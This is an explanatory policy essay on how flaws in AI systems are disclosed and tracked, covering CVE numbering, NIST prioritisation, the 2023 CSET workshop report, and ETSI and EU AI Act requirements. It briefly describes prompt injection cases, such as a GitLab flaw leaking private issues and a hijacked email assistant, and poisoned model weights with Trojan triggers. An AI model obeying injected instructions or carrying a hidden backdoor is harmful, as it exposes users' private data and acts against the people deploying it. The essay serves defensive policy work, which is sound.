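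A fix is hard to define for the same reason. Cattell, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) proposed a separate process for machine learning, "Coordinated Flaw Disclosure", partly because reports about models have to meet a threshold of statistical validity. Suppose a finder reports that an attack worked in 3 of 10 attempts. The true rate could be from about 7% to 65%. The developer retrains the model and repeats the attack ten times, and it fails every time. If retraining had only cut the rate from 30% to 10%, there would still be a 35% chance of that result. For LangChain, by contrast, repeating the malicious text once is enough to show whether the old attack still runs.

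Even when a report concerns only one model, it may not be obvious who must be told about the flaw. One company may have trained the original model, another may have adapted it, and a third may sell the product that contains it.

### Prompt injection and poisoned weights

Some AI flaws fall between the two cases. In February 2025, GitLab, a platform for software developers, received a CVE number for a prompt injection that let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue (a note about a bug or task). The record, as reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists the affected releases, such as those from 17.8 up to but not including 17.8.2, and uses a weakness category made for language model prompts. Reporting worked here because GitLab had a product with numbered releases and could change how that product built its prompts. The record doesn't imply that anyone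 repaired the product's underlying language model.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVE numbers should generally be assigned to flaws in frameworks and applications, not in models. It would assign one to a model only if the model failed at its intended function in a way that broke a security property, and only if the problem was specific to that model, so that the number would help users fix it. NVIDIA thinks models almost never meet either condition, because most attacks exploit properties that all models share.

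The argument about usefulness is strong, since thousands of entries recording that a classifier can be fooled would make it hard to find the entries people can act on. The argument about function is weaker. NVIDIA writes that a fooled model "applies its parameters as trained", but LangChain's calculator also ran its code as written. That was still a flaw because nobody wanted a calculator to do it, just as nobody wants a sign reader to misread stop signs. NVIDIA also says the application should be responsible for detecting or limiting hostile queries. An application can limit queries, but a car can't control who puts stickers on signs. NVIDIA sells AI products, so it has an interest in where the responsibility falls.

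It allows one exception, for a deliberately poisoned model. The weights file is then a definite object that users can identify and delete. To get a number for it, a finder would need evidence that others can check. Trigger inversion can supply that evidence, because anyone can try the recovered trigger on the file, but a vendor could easily dispute the result of a weight analysis.

### The 2023 report and its advice

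These difficulties were already clear to the industry staff, academics, lawyers and officials who attended a July 2022 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Stanford Cyber Policy Center. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

They found that AI flaws differ from ordinary software flaws in four main ways. First, AI flaws arise from the interaction of data and training algorithm, so they are hard to predict before training ends. Second, patching may require expensive retraining, may make the model perform worse, and may not be possible at all. Third, a flaw or a defence may exist only briefly, or only in one locally adapted copy of a model. Fourth, it is often unclear what counts as a flaw, since a person in sunglasses, for example, may confuse a facial recognition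 system without attacking it.

Even so, the participants didn't think the differences justified separate processes. They considered CVE numbers, CVSS scores and coordinated disclosure broad enough for many AI flaws. The report defines a vulnerability as anything that allows a violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy", which can cover a model that can be misled as well as a flaw in code. It recommends experimenting with the existing processes and warns organisations against handing the work to security teams without extra training and resources. It also suggests learning from researchers on algorithmic bias, who have long studied how poor data and design choices cause harm.

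This advice was sensible, but it rested on the participants' judgement because there was almost no experience to draw on. As of September 2022, Jonathan Spring and his co-authors knew of only one entry in the database about a flaw in a model, the Proofpoint one. The agreement between official sources is also less impressive than it looks, because Spring co-wrote the CERT/CC note, this report and CISA's later posts, which all treat AI as software.

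The participants did not agree on whether to keep a flaw secret if it has no fix. One argued for more secrecy, because publication would help attackers while users still had no fix. Another argued for less, because users need to know about the flaw to protect themselves, and the usual reason for secrecy, giving the vendor time to write a fix, does not apply. The answer probably depends on whether users can protect themselves. If they can turn off a tool or require approval for an action, they should hear about the flaw quickly. But publishing a working design for an adversarial patch that hides military vehicles would mostly help attackers.

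### What has happened since

The CVE programme set up an AI working group, which asked its members which AI problems should get a CVE number. Minutes from January 2025 describe the answers as "surprisingly mixed" (CVE Program, 2025). By October the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products, covering prompt injection and model files that run malicious code when opened. The group stressed that most problems arise in applications rather than in models (CVE Board, 2025), which is close to NVIDIA's position. The board was still discussing whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

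People who find flaws also need a company that will accept their reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, by Piao, Li and Woods, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no established process. Someone who finds a serious flaw in one of these vendors' products may have to choose between publishing it and keeping quiet.

Meanwhile, the number of ordinary flaws has grown faster than NIST can process them. NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that those in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. It enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, more than ever before, and still fell behind. Since 15 April 2026 it has given priority to three groups:

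- flaws that CISA lists as known to have been exploited, which NIST aims to enrich within one business day
- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in "critical software", such as programs that run with elevated privileges or have direct access to a network or computing resources

Everything else still gets an entry, but NIST doesn't schedule it for enrichment. NIST also no longer routinely adds its own severity score if the numbering authority has supplied one.

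The rules don't mention AI, but they affect AI tools unevenly. An agent framework that runs commands on a server should count as critical software. A small library for labelling training images may not, though attackers who want to poison training data might well prefer to target it because it handles that data. If no federal agency uses the library, NIST might not list which versions a flaw affects, and a company whose scanner relies on that list might get no alert. The company can email NIST to ask it to enrich the record, but only if it already knows about the flaw. Companies that build AI products should therefore keep their own list of components and check it against the developers' announcements.

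Some of the growth comes from AI systems that search software for flaws. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets leading AI companies issue CVE numbers for flaws their systems find, if a human has validated them. The companies have to contact the supplier first. If the supplier isn't a numbering authority, they can publish after 72 hours unless another authority has already done so. Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have received this temporary status. The pilot covers flaws found by AI, and it places no new duty on these companies to report flaws in their own models.

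More than 700 people registered for a CVE Program (2026) forum on the subject that July. Participants complained about duplicate reports, invented reports, and records that don't clearly identify the affected product. They supported more work on data standards but reached no clear consensus on wider changes.

### What the standards require

Standards can address flaws before anyone reports them by setting out what developers should do before release. The five most important documents here differ in how much they require.

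The taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues (NIST AI 100-2) provides shared names for attacks and defences and describes the limits of the defences. The Cyber AI Profile (NIST IR 8596) applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI, listing outcomes an organisation should aim for when it secures its AI systems, uses AI for defence, or prepares for attackers who use AI. The control overlays are more concrete. They adapt NIST's catalogue of security controls, which US federal agencies already have to use, to particular cases such as an assistant built on a language model or a group of agents.

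EN 304 223, published by the European standards organisation ETSI, sets baseline requirements for AI systems from design to disposal. It gives separate duties to developers, operators and those who control the data. Developers must, for example, test a system's security before release and treat a major update as a new version that needs testing again.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the only one of the five that is law. It requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned data, poisoned pretrained components, evasion, and attacks on confidentiality. The National Law Review reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

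| Document | What it requires | Evidence it accepts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | Nothing; it supplies terms | None | Final version published in March 2025 |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Nothing binding; it sets out desired outcomes | The organisation's own assessment | Preliminary draft published in December 2025 |
| NIST control overlays | Specific controls, for those who adopt them | Documents, interviews and tests of each control | Concept published in August 2025, with overlays to follow in stages |
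| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security duties for each role | Records of design, testing and maintenance | Published European standard; voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | An "appropriate" level of security for high-risk systems | Technical documentation and a conformity assessment, often by the provider itself | Law since 2024, but not yet applicable in December 2026 |

None of them sets a maximum attack success rate. Suppose stickers fool a sign reader in 40% of attempts. If its developer has tested it, recorded the result, trained it on altered images and warned customers, the developer could satisfy most of the ETSI requirements, because they are mainly about whether someone has done the work. Whether 40% is "appropriate" under Article 15 would depend on the use and on technical standards that European bodies are writing to support the Act. Leaving out a number is reasonable in a document that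 covers both film recommendations and medical devices, but it makes compliance weak evidence of how well a particular model resists attack.

Most of the requirements are familiar from ordinary security engineering: lists of components, access controls, logs, testing and plans for incidents. The parts specific to AI list the attacks a developer has to consider, but they can't prescribe a reliable defence where researchers haven't found one.

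### Gaps in practice, and the best available remedies

**Severity.** There is no agreed way to rate the severity of a flaw in a model. The most useful supplement to CVSS is probably Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which helps an organisation decide how urgently to act. The GitLab record already includes an SSVC entry, which lists no known exploitation, no way to automate the attack, and total technical impact. The CVE programme recommends SSVC to the AI companies in its pilot. A record about a model should also give the attack success rate, as a supplier's test results should, because an owner who sees "total impact" will act differently if the attack works once in 10,000 tries.

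Musser and colleagues found no systematic way to track models and data sets along with their flaws, so nobody could tell how widespread a vulnerable model was. If 200 companies have adapted a published model and someone finds a Trojan in the original, most of them may never learn that their version could contain it. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes a record with fields for the model's type and version, the root cause of the flaw and the products affected. The record would be more useful if it also named the parent model and included a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model file that changes if anyone alters the weights. A company could then check whether it has the file named in a warning, although a hash can't show that the original was clean. Developers could start publishing hashes now, since this is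 standard practice for software downloads.

**Incident data.** Companies have little reason to publish attacks on their own systems. Some participants in the 2022 workshop thought that the attention AI flaws attract makes firms even less willing to disclose them, and that firms may prefer not to look for them. Yet several people from industry and government said they would benefit from exchanging information regularly. Public collections of incidents are too incomplete to provide this information. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on vulnerability disclosure and AI security, proposes an independent third party to monitor the reporting of AI security incidents and advise those affected. That body would be most useful if companies could report attacks to it in confidence, including failed ones, and it published only combined figures. Failed attacks may be the only warning others get, but they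 cause no harm that would oblige a company to report them.

Several companies may be able to respond to a flaw in an AI system, and each can reasonably say that one of the others should act. If an attacker hijacks the sales manager's email assistant, the company that trained the model could retrain it, the company that sells the assistant could restrict what it does with untrusted text, and her employer could take away its permission to confirm discounts. Musser and colleagues noted that CVE rules generally leave a product's owner to define what counts as a vulnerability, but that an AI system may have several owners. ETSI's division of duties helps, and the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with the suppliers of their components.

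Until such duties apply more widely, the best remedy is a contract that names one company to receive reports, sets a deadline for the model's maker to warn the others about a flaw or a change of weights, and specifies who repeats the security tests afterwards. In this example, the assistant's seller is the natural choice to receive reports because it knows which model it uses and who its customers are. But a small seller may have little power to get such terms from a leading AI developer.
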